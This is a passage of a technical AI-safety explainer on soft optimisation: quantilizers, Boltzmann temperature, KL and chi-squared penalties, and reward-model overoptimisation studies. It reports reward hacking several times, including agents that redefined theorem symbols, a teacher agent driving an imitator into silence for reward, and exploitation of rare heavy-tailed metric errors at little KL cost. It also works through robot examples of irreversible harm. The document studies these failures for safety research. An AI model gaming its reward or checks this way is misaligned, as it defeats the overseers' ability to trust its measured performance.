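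In both cases, people are protected because the base distribution makes dangerous plans rare. An efficient code for that distribution gives common plans short names and rare plans long ones. Of the five plans, D takes 3.3 bits to name and E takes 10, so a maximiser limited to four bits can choose D but not E. If all five names were the same length, three bits would be enough to name E. The limit is therefore useful only if dangerous plans have long names.

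The two agents can achieve similar scores, but their risks can still differ. A maximiser sends the best message every time, so if a harmful plan happens to have a short name, the maximiser always chooses it. The quantilizer chooses that plan with at most 1/q times its probability under the base distribution.

### New tasks and learned imitators

All these protections assume a safe base distribution, and a new kind of task may not have one. For example, nobody has a record of how trusted people run a large economy with the help of advanced AI. Even where records exist, good plans may be very rare in them. If only one human plan in a million would succeed at a difficult task, the agent has to set q at about one in a million to be likely to choose such a plan. The guarantee then only limits expected harm to a million times that of ordinary human behaviour. Quantilizers are therefore best suited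 to tasks where doing moderately better than people is enough.

A model that imitates trusted people by predicting what they would do in a new situation may not fill the gap. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A careful imitator is uncertain about situations it has never seen, so it gives some probability to actions that the people would never take. An agent that seeks high scores can find those actions and make them much more likely.

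Keeping an agent close to an imitator of trusted people, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the imitator gives it a small probability, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is small. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

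Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that assigns probability to every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and gives simpler ones more prior probability. For each hypothesis, these include a twin that makes the same predictions until a specified new event happens, then predicts score-maximising behaviour. Past data cannot rule out the twin, because the event has not happened yet. The twin's program is longer only by the code needed to recognise the event and search for a high-scoring policy. If this takes n extra bits, the twin keeps at least 2^(−n) times the probability of the original hypothesis.

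Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the twin's policy with a total KL divergence of roughly n bits, however long it continues. Cohen and colleagues prove that collecting more human data raises this divergence extremely slowly, because there is nearly always some simple event that has not happened yet. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

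They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base distribution. The agent's total KL divergence from that distribution was limited to about 14 or 29 bits (10 or 20 nats) per conversation.

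With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half of the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With the smaller budget, the agent moved toward the same behavior, but with only moderate success.

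Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared the transcripts and picked the original model's teacher over the trained one 85 per cent of the time for the smaller budget and 89 per cent for the larger. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of silent replies stayed about the same or rose. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence over a whole conversation instead of the average per word.

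The experiment confirms that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't test the whole theory, which concerns an ideal imitator that no computer can run. The behaviour, staying silent, was also only rude. The theorem requires that maximising reward is itself simple, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

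Quantilizers have this problem too. Suppose trusted people would never choose E, and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent only because it is uncertain. The 1/q bound still holds, but it is relative to the imitator's probabilities rather than people's, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 might choose E 1 per cent of the time.

Replacing KL divergence with another distance may not help. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability the agent moves from some plans to others. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on this distance makes only the highest-scoring actions more likely. In the five-plan example, a limit of 10 percentage points would let the agent raise E from 0.1 to 10.1 per cent, even if the base distribution were a perfect copy of human behaviour.

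The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any hypothesis about human behaviour that is still plausible. If three plausible hypotheses give E probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help.

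As long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator also stays within that budget of the people being imitated. The cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over time, so requests eventually become rare. But nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this method, and Cohen and colleagues have no experimental results for it. The method might also prevent the agent from using good strategies that no person would think of.

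### Aiming for a range

SatisfIA's aspiration-based agents aim to bring the expected total of some quantity within a target range. The 2024 paper on these agents assumes a world model with a limited number of steps and no loops. With one quantity, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Before acting, the agent works backwards through the world model to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve after each action.
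2. It picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes, including at random.
3. If the candidate cannot meet the target, the agent gives it the nearest target it can meet and finds another action that misses in the opposite direction.
4. It chooses between the two actions at random, with probabilities that bring the expected total back into the range. It makes the original candidate as likely as possible.
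5. After seeing the result, it adjusts the target to what is achievable from the new state and repeats the process.

Suppose the target is exactly ten apples. The candidate action is to visit a small shop that sells at most six, and the alternative is a market with a minimum order of twelve. The agent goes to the shop and aims for six with probability 1/3, or goes to the market and aims for twelve with probability 2/3. The expected number of apples is 6 × 1/3 + 12 × 2/3 = 10.

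If the world model is correct and the target is achievable, the algorithm provably meets the target. It also handles targets that involve several quantities, such as buying ten oranges or apples in total for at most one euro each. The user can put the trade-off between number and price into the target without having to combine them into one score.

The design is related to *satisficing*, which means accepting any result above a threshold. A satisficer that needs at least ten apples could still maximise the number of apples. An aspiration-based agent can start with the same open-ended target, but its target range may narrow as it goes along, and the narrower range can exclude the maximum.

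The guarantee covers only the expected total. A coin toss between no apples and twenty would also meet a target of ten, so the paper suggests choosing candidate actions that keep the variance low. A plan can also collect exactly ten apples and do serious damage that the target does not account for. The designer is free to choose the candidates and can make such damage less likely, for instance by favouring actions that leave the agent less able to cause disorder in the world, or actions close to a default policy learned from people. Using a default policy again requires a trusted base distribution.

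Aspirations work best when a task has a natural amount that counts as enough, and human power has no obvious amount like that. A designer could ask the agent to keep human power near its present level, but the agent would then have no reason to unlock the door for the person on the grid.

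## Setting how soft the choice should be

The designer must choose a setting for each soft rule, such as β in the Boltzmann rule or q in the quantilizer. Heitzig and Potham describe a trade-off in which a low β risks actions that the metric already scores as bad, and a high β risks actions that only seem good.

### How the best β depends on the errors

Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans. The metric correctly scores 900 of them, which take away a person's choices, at 0 bits, and another 99 at 3 bits. The last plan scores 4 bits but has a true value of −10 because it does harm that the metric doesn't measure. At β = 1, the three groups have weights of 900, 99 × 8 = 792 and 16, for a total of 1,708. The expected true value is (792 × 3 − 16 × 10)/1,708, or 1.30.

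| β | Chance of a plan the metric knows is bad | Chance of the flawed plan | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 53% | 0.9% | 1.30 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.4% | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Infinity | 0% | 100% | −10 |

The true value peaks at a β of about 2.2, and at β = 5 the agent does worse than if it chose at random. The best β depends on the error. If the flawed plan's true value were −100, the best β would be about 0.9, and if it were −1,000, random choice would beat any positive β. If the true value stayed at −10 but the metric scored the plan at 8 bits instead of 4, the best β would be about 0.6. If the plan were worth the 4 bits it scored, a higher β would always be better. A designer who knew which case applied could correct the score, so in practice choosing β means guessing how large and how common the errors are.

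The right β also depends on the scale of the score. The Boltzmann rule uses only the product β × Q, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Other parameters of the power metric also rescale the score. For one person at one moment, the long-term score is ρ × η × ξ × I, so a designer who raises ξ from 1 to 2 to protect the weak also doubles the effective β.

How long a harm lasts makes an even bigger difference. Suppose one person has 3 bits of power, the discount factor is 0.99, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and β is 5. An action that permanently removes all the person's choices raises the total penalty from 12.5 to 100, so the agent is 32,768 times as likely to choose a harmless alternative. If the action removes those choices for only one step, the penalty rises to 13.4, and the agent is 1.4 times as likely to choose the alternative.

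An agent would not need softening if it could accurately discount every score for its likely error. *AISC team report*, by a team at the 2023 AI Safety Camp, gives examples in which the shape of the error distribution matters. In one, the errors are normally distributed, but their spread varies randomly between actions. A moderately high score is usually reliable, but an extremely high one probably comes from an action whose errors vary widely. The expected true value therefore rises with the score at first, then falls back towards the average. In another example, the errors cluster around three values, and the expected true value rises and falls more than once. No β suits such a case well, because the Boltzmann rule always makes an action with a higher score more likely.

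### What language-model training has measured

The most detailed measurements of over-optimisation come from language models, where the metric is usually a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Checking the true value at every stage would take many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They treated a small model's score as the metric and the gold model's score as the true value.

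They optimised the metric in two ways. *Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as before, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The true value then closely followed these curves:

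- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the metric. In both cases the true value rises, peaks and then falls while the metric keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gain peaked at n = 1,000, it would reach zero only at an n of about 50 billion. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

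Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to how much optimisation was safe, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The optimisation method mattered more, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. A safe KL budget for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

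Developers can also use the curves to estimate the gain from renewing the metric. If they divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each, the predicted true value rises by b × d × ln k. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances from each stage add up to d.

The experiment defines the gold model as correct, so it leaves out any gap between what people's labels reward and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the metric deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

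Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true value and found that the curve found earlier for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds the amount of data to the formula. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and metrics based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It held for both best-of-n and reweighting a base distribution. Under this formula, more divergence stops helping once K exceeds log M,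 up to a constant factor. Doubling that limit requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

### KL penalties in current training

Some developers adjust the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. For a given divergence, it raised the metric but brought no measurable gain in true value. They set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments, though they caution that this finding may depend on other training settings. Their training algorithm also limited how much the model could change at each step, which seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

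Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. DAPO, an open-source training recipe published in 2025 by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. DAPO's reward comes from checking final answers against known solutions, which leaves fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward model does. But automatic checks can have flaws too, as the agents that redefined symbols in theorems showed.

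DAPO also changes a limit on the training updates to keep the model's *entropy*, the variety of its choices, from collapsing. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform base distribution, so it does not keep an agent close to behaviour people trust.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty limits how much an agent's behaviour can change, but it does not always limit how far the metric can rise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether it does depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Financial returns are an example, whereas a normal distribution is *light-tailed*.

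Suppose an ordinary action has a chance of 1/t³ of scoring above t, which is a heavy tail. An agent behaves normally except that, with probability 10/t, it picks an action that scores above t. Its average score then rises by at least about 10, whatever the value of t. For t = 1,000, it picks such an action 1 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from normal behaviour is 0.22 bits. For t = 1 million, it does so once in 100,000 choices, and the divergence is 0.0004 bits. The agent can therefore raise its average score by any amount while keeping the divergence close to zero. If the chance of scoring above t were 2^(−t), a light tail, the same policy would have a divergence of about 10 bits for either value of t.

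When the heavy tail comes from errors in the metric, the true value hardly changes, because the agent so rarely departs from normal behaviour. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They add that training may not produce such policies, since many other policies also score well.

A KL penalty works when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The best policy then reweights the base distribution by an exponential of the score. Since the score is the true value plus the error, this weight is the product of one factor for the true value and one for the error. The first factor favours actions with a high true value, whatever the errors are. If the true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the gain in true value equals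 the square root of the KL divergence in nats, much like the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

Heavy-tailed errors affect quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among all actions above a score threshold, and prove that with such errors its true value eventually returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. For example, suppose true value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the metric is exact except that one plan in 1,000, chosen at random, gets 20 extra points. A quantilizer's average true value is then about 1.7 at q = 0.1, 2.4 at q = 0.01 and zero at q = 0.001, where nearly every plan in the top slice is there because of the error.

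Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value has a standard deviation of 1, and the metric is exact for very good and very bad actions but has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre ones. These errors average out to zero, but an extreme score is more likely to come from a mediocre action with a large positive error than from an excellent action, so strong optimisation selects mediocre actions.

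They think dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true value fall, since open reward models seem to have light-tailed scores. They scored 16,000 texts from a language model and found an approximately normal distribution. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. An agent that used the best of these 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of 13 nats. A more powerful search might still find worse cases.

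The heavy-tail result doesn't apply to a bounded metric, because no rare action can have an enormous score. The limit has to apply to each outcome. If a designer limits only the *average* score, an agent near that limit gains more by reducing its KL penalty than by raising its score, and the true value it achieves falls back towards the base policy's.

Bounding the reward makes the agent ignore real differences beyond the limits. A trading agent with capped rewards would score a large loss the same as a ruinous one if both were past the limit. Bounding is therefore safest when the enormous scores are errors and the true value has no such extremes.

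Heitzig and Potham's metric is bounded if the list of goals is finite, because a person's power cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals. With a billion goals, the maximum is about 30 bits. Even with β and the other parameters set to 1, a 30-bit advantage would make one plan a billion times as likely as another. The bound therefore offers little protection at realistic settings.

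### Penalties that charge more for rare actions

Replacing the KL penalty with the *chi-squared (χ²) divergence* can stop an agent from exploiting rare errors for only a small penalty. The χ² divergence is the average, over the agent's own choices, of P(a)/base(a) − 1. Each time the agent chooses an action that it has made 1,000 times as likely, the KL penalty is about 10 bits, while the χ² penalty is 999. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.22 bits, but χ² is about 100,000. An agent can shift the average of any quantity by at most σ × √χ², where σ is the quantity's standard deviation under the base distribution. Errors with a finite standard deviation therefore cannot inflate the score much unless χ² is large.

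Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this to guarantee a minimum true value. They assume that the metric and the true value have a correlation of r under the base policy. If both gains are in standard deviations, then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) × (gain in metric − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Maximising the right-hand side penalises √χ² with strength σ × √(1 − r²), where σ is the metric's standard deviation. The strength is 0.44σ at r = 0.9 and 0.14σ at r = 0.99. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework.

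Laidlaw and colleagues also use a penalty that compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action there, whereas the usual penalty compares the actions the policies take in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy, but over time it pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects this kind of drift.

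They tested these penalties in five environments. In each, optimising the metric without a penalty did worse than the base policy. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
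| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states, and χ²'s small advantage over KL is within the variation between runs. In glucose control, nearly all the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions, since a KL penalty on both reached −48.9. On the tomato grid, using χ² made a larger difference than comparing states.

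The table also shows every penalty at its best, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that χ² penalties on visited states worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes a wrong guess less harmful.

### Deriving the setting from the metric's quality

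Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can also guide the choice of q. A quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1, because every action it uses becomes 1/q times as likely. If scores under the base distribution are normally distributed, the bound gives the q with the best guaranteed gain for each correlation.

| Correlation r | Best q | Guaranteed gain in true value (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | None | None |
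| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 0.035 | 1.48 |

Even a metric with a correlation of 0.9 justifies sampling only from about the top fifth of ordinary behaviour. If the correlation is below about 0.6, the bound guarantees no gain at any q.

The method needs a reliable estimate of r, and rare disasters can make the estimate very inaccurate. In the earlier example of five plans, a trusted person chose plan E 0.1 per cent of the time. If E has a true value of −1,000, the true correlation is slightly below zero. But a designer who samples 100 of the person's choices has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing E, and would then measure a correlation of 1.

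If a designer can estimate how uncertain each score is, the safest policy may avoid the very top of the ranking when the scores there are too uncertain, so it need not be a quantilizer. More generally, nearly every penalty is the best response to some worst case, so choosing a penalty means choosing which errors to guard against.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues instead decide when to stop optimising. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so the possible policies form a many-sided solid and a reward function is a direction. Optimising the metric moves a policy that starts inside the solid in the metric's direction until it reaches a face, then along that face. If the angle between the metric and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first stretch improves both. Moving along a face can lower the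 true reward, and the risk grows as optimisation continues.

The stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the metric and the true reward. At each step, the designer measures how much the metric rises per unit of change in behaviour, and stops training when this rate drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the fastest possible rate. Up to that point, no true reward within the allowed angle can have fallen.

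Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, varying the strength of optimisation with the Boltzmann rule and a related entropy bonus. Stronger optimisation eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. In the others, the hardest optimisation did as well as any softer setting. The metrics were random mixtures of the true reward and an unrelated one, so this rate may not apply to metrics that people design.

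The rule prevented every one of these falls, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Setting θ too high is safe but loses more reward.

Benjamin Kolb's proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* sets a score threshold instead of q. The agent samples from the plans in the base distribution that score above the threshold. The cut-off starts out gradual, so that ordinary learning methods can handle it, and sharpens during training. Choosing a threshold may be easier than choosing q when a task has a natural standard of success. But a plan may score above the threshold because it is good or because the agent was lucky, so a simple version of the method can teach an agent to take the wrong risks.

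In their 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham raised β from 1 to 5 during training, so that the robot explored widely at first and became more predictable later. Gradually reducing randomness in this way is called *annealing*. They chose the final value "to avoid over-optimization", but the paper's main text does not derive it from the size of the metric's errors or compare it with other values. The experiment could not have shown whether 5 was too high, because the metric and the world model had no known flaws on the grid it used.

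A designer could use annealing to choose β by checking the true value at each stage and stopping when it no longer improves. These checks would have to use independent human judgement, since the metric will usually keep rising after the true value has peaked. They would also have to cover enough of the agent's choices to find rare disasters. At β = 1 in the example with 1,000 plans, the agent takes the flawed plan less than once in 100 choices, so a short trial would probably miss it.

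## Checking what the agent does about irreversible actions

A soft agent occasionally takes a poor action. Someone can cook another meal if it burns one, but nobody can undo the damage if it demolishes a house or causes a death even once. Before letting such an agent act, a designer needs to know how likely it is to take each irreversible action available to it.

### Harms the metric recognises and harms it misses

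Softness has opposite effects on recognised and unrecognised harms. A *recognised* harm lowers the score, as when the robot on the grid locks the human in. An *unrecognised* harm leaves the score unchanged or raises it, as when the world model represents a rotten staircase as sound. Suppose an agent has one harmless action and one harmful action, with scores one bit apart.

| Rule | Chance of the harmful action if it scores one bit lower (recognised) | Chance if it scores one bit higher (unrecognised) |
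|---|---|---|
| Hard maximisation | 0% | 100% |
| β = 5 | 3% | 97% |
| β = 1 | 33% | 67% |
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% |

At β = 5, softness makes the unrecognised harm 3 percentage points less likely and the recognised harm 3 points more likely. With two actions, these changes are always equal in size, so softness reduces harm overall only if unrecognised harms are more common or more serious than recognised ones. A wider gap in scores makes both changes smaller. If the harmful action scores four bits too high, the agent at β = 5 avoids it only once in a million choices.

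### How likely a recognised harm is

Under Heitzig and Potham's power law, the odds between two actions are the ratio of their total penalties, raised to the power β. Suppose ξ and η are 1, β is 5, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent affects only one person. A person with 1 bit of power adds a penalty of ½ per step, and a person with none adds 1. An action that permanently removes that person's only choice therefore doubles the total penalty. The odds against it are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, so the agent takes it about 3 per cent of the time. If the person starts with 10 bits and the action removes them all, the penalty rises by a factor of 1,024, and the chance falls to about one in 10¹⁵.

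The agent is thus least careful with the people who have the least to lose. The reward has a lower bound because nobody's penalty can exceed 1, so the closer a person's penalty already is to 1, the less a further loss counts. For someone who will have 0 bits whatever happens, death adds nothing to the penalty. When choosing between killing that person and doing nothing, the agent is equally likely to do either. A hard maximiser would also be indifferent, so the fault is in the metric.

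Two other circumstances weaken the agent's caution, because the rule compares *totals*.

| Irreversible harm | Total penalty after the harmless action | Total penalty after the harmful one | Chance of the harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only person drops from 1 bit to 0 | 50 | 100 | 3% |
| The only person drops from 3 bits to 0 | 12.5 | 100 | 1 in 33,000 |
| The only person drops from 10 bits to 0 | 0.098 | 100 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
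| 100 people all drop from 3 bits to 0 | 1,250 | 10,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| One of 100 people drops from 3 bits to 0 | 1,250 | 1,337.5 | 42% |
| The only person drops from 3 bits to 0, but only after 500 steps | 12.5 | 13.1 | 44% |

The agent is as unlikely to cause a catastrophe that strikes everybody as it is to cause the same loss to one person living alone. But if the harm strikes one person in a hundred, the other 99 dilute it, and the agent takes the harmful action nearly half the time. To be as careful with that person as with someone living alone, it would need a β of about 154. A β that works on a grid with one human could make the agent reckless in a town.

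Delay has a similar effect. The odds stay the same only if every consequence is delayed equally. That isn't the case in the last row of the table, where the person lives normally for 500 steps under either action. Those steps make up most of the discounted total, so the later loss hardly changes it.

A hard maximiser would avoid the harm in all six rows. Softness creates these risks, although the metric determines how large they are.

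### Many decisions

If an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophic act in each decision and makes 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over the same number of decisions, the chance per decision must be about one in a million. At β = 5, this requires a gap of four bits between the catastrophic act and its alternative. With a gap of one bit, a catastrophe is more likely than not within 23 decisions.

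The quantilizer's guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. At q = 0.1 the bound for a single decision is a factor of 10, but if the agent quantilizes six decisions in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become 10⁶ times as likely as in the base distribution. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, and a trusted person would take each of them one time in ten. The person would carry out the whole plan once in a million attempts. If each step scores highest on the metric, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 carries out the plan every time. This multiplication is one reason for the poor behaviour that MIRI reports in repeated games.

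The remedy is to soften the choice once, over whole plans. Carey does this for multi-step tasks by treating an entire policy as a single action. The quantilizer draws one policy from the top tenth and follows it to the end, so the six-step plan has at most a ten-in-a-million chance of being drawn. The agent can still respond to events, because a policy specifies what to do in every state. But it has to keep the policy it drew, because if it draws a new one after each surprise, the factors of ten multiply again.

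The tighter bound reduces performance, because picking from the top tenth of whole plans is a much weaker selection than picking from the top tenth six times. An agent that softens each decision separately must sample from the top 68 per cent each time to keep the same bound of 10 over six decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, it would have to sample from the top 99.98 per cent, which is almost pure imitation.

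Choosing a whole plan once, instead of deciding step by step, helps much less when there is no base distribution. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 opportunities for an act that ends the world, and each plan that uses one of them gets a ten-thousandth of the weight of the safe plan. Together, the 10,000 harmful plans weigh as much as the safe plan, so the agent picks one of them half the time, compared with 63 per cent when it decides step by step. The quantilizer avoids this because its bound applies to all the harmful plans together.

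### An agent that expects its own mistakes

An agent that plans ahead can take its own randomness into account. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this in the supplement to their 2025 paper with a robot that faces a row of boxes containing switches. Each switch controls one aspect of the world. Humans can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, hand over switches and operate the switches it keeps, but it cannot talk.

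The robot opens box after box and hands over the readable switches, since each one gives the human another choice. It keeps the rest, because handing them over would take time and give the human nothing useful. It ends up controlling more of the world than the human does, though it has no reason to use its switches unless that unlocks the next box.

Now suppose that some switches destroy the world, and that later boxes contain a larger share of them. With a finite β, the robot has some chance of operating any switch it holds. At some point the expected damage from such a mistake outweighs the benefit to the human, and a robot that anticipates its own mistakes does best to stop opening boxes. A robot with a smaller β reaches this point sooner, but it is also more likely to open another box by mistake.

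The result depends strongly on β. Suppose opening one last box would permanently raise the only person's power from 3 to 4 bits, but would also give the robot a switch that destroys the world. The robot can open the box or leave it shut for good. With ξ, η and ρ at 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 12.5 if the box stays shut, 6.25 if the robot opens it and never uses the switch, and 100 once the world is destroyed. If the robot correctly predicts its own later behaviour over a long horizon, it acts as follows.

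| β | Chance of opening the box | Chance per step of destroying the world once the box is open |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 1 in a million |
| 4 | 94% | 1 in 59,000 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 49% |

A feedback loop causes the jump between β = 4 and β = 3. At β = 3, later slips are likely enough to make the future with an open box look noticeably worse. Destroying the world now then looks less bad by comparison, which makes slips even more likely, until the robot expects to lose the world almost whatever it does. The robot is right to leave the box shut, but if it opens the box by mistake, it destroys the world almost at once.

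The robot at β = 5 looks much safer, but its slips also accumulate, giving it about a 9 per cent chance of destroying the world over 100,000 steps. It opens the box anyway because its discount factor gives little weight to anything beyond the first few hundred steps.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could *plan* with a small β, so that it allows for its own later mistakes, and *act* with a larger one, so that it makes fewer of them. In the example, a robot that plans with β = 3 and acts with β = 5 opens the box only once in 30,000 choices. But once the box is open, it still has a 48 per cent chance of destroying the world at each step. It expects the world to be lost almost regardless of what it does now, so its two options look almost equally bad and a larger β has little effect on which one it chooses. The suggestion therefore helps the robot avoid dangerous situations but doesn't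 make it careful once it is in one.

### Asking before acting

Other kinds of caution, such as asking for confirmation, come from the metric and would remain if the robot maximised fully. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and the robot commits to the number of times, k, that it will ask. The person gives an order and then has to confirm it k − 1 times. Each time, they choose the wrong answer by mistake with probability ε. If all k answers agree, the robot obeys. Otherwise the procedure starts again.

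A round ends with the right action with probability (1 − ε)^k and with the wrong one with probability ε^k. More questions catch more mistakes, but they also take time, and the person's discount factor γ makes a delayed result worth less. With r = 1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k as the chance of a restart, the person's capability for the goal they want is

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k r).

The 2026 paper gives this formula. The version in the 2025 supplement omits the first factor, γ^k, because it does not discount the first round. This difference changes the answer when γ = 0.99 and the mistake rate is 10 per cent.

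| Requests, including the first order | Chance that the robot ends up doing the wrong thing | C, 2025 formula | C, 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.984 | **0.964** |
| 3 | 0.14% | **0.988** | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The robot therefore makes three requests in the 2025 version and two in the 2026 version. The 2026 formula is more natural, since the person has to wait through the first round too.

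The number of requests also depends on how careless the person is. Under the 2026 formula, the robot asks once if the mistake rate is 1 per cent, twice at 10 per cent and three times at 40 per cent. At 49 per cent it goes back to asking once, because a person that careless would hardly ever confirm a correct order. An agent that maximises channel capacity ignores human mistakes and has no reason to ask.

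These figures assume a robot that cares only about the person's present power. A more far-sighted robot asks more often, because the person can't change their mind once it has carried out an irreversible order, and each question keeps the choice open for longer. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot will obey eventually, since a person whose orders never take effect would not have the choice at all. But some of its questions would then serve to delay the action instead of catching mistakes, which would be a problem for someone who needs an irreversible operation quickly.

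Soft maximisation makes the robot ask for confirmation less reliably. Suppose the robot can commit to between one and four requests and uses the 2026 formula with ζ = 2, ξ = η = 1 and β = 5. It then acts on the first order 14 per cent of the time, asks twice 31 per cent, three times 30 per cent and four times 25 per cent. The options differ in power by fractions of a bit, which is too little for a β of 5 to separate them. A designer who wants reliable confirmation before irreversible actions would do better to require it outright than to rely on the objective for it.

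### Handing over something dangerous

In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes all the others.

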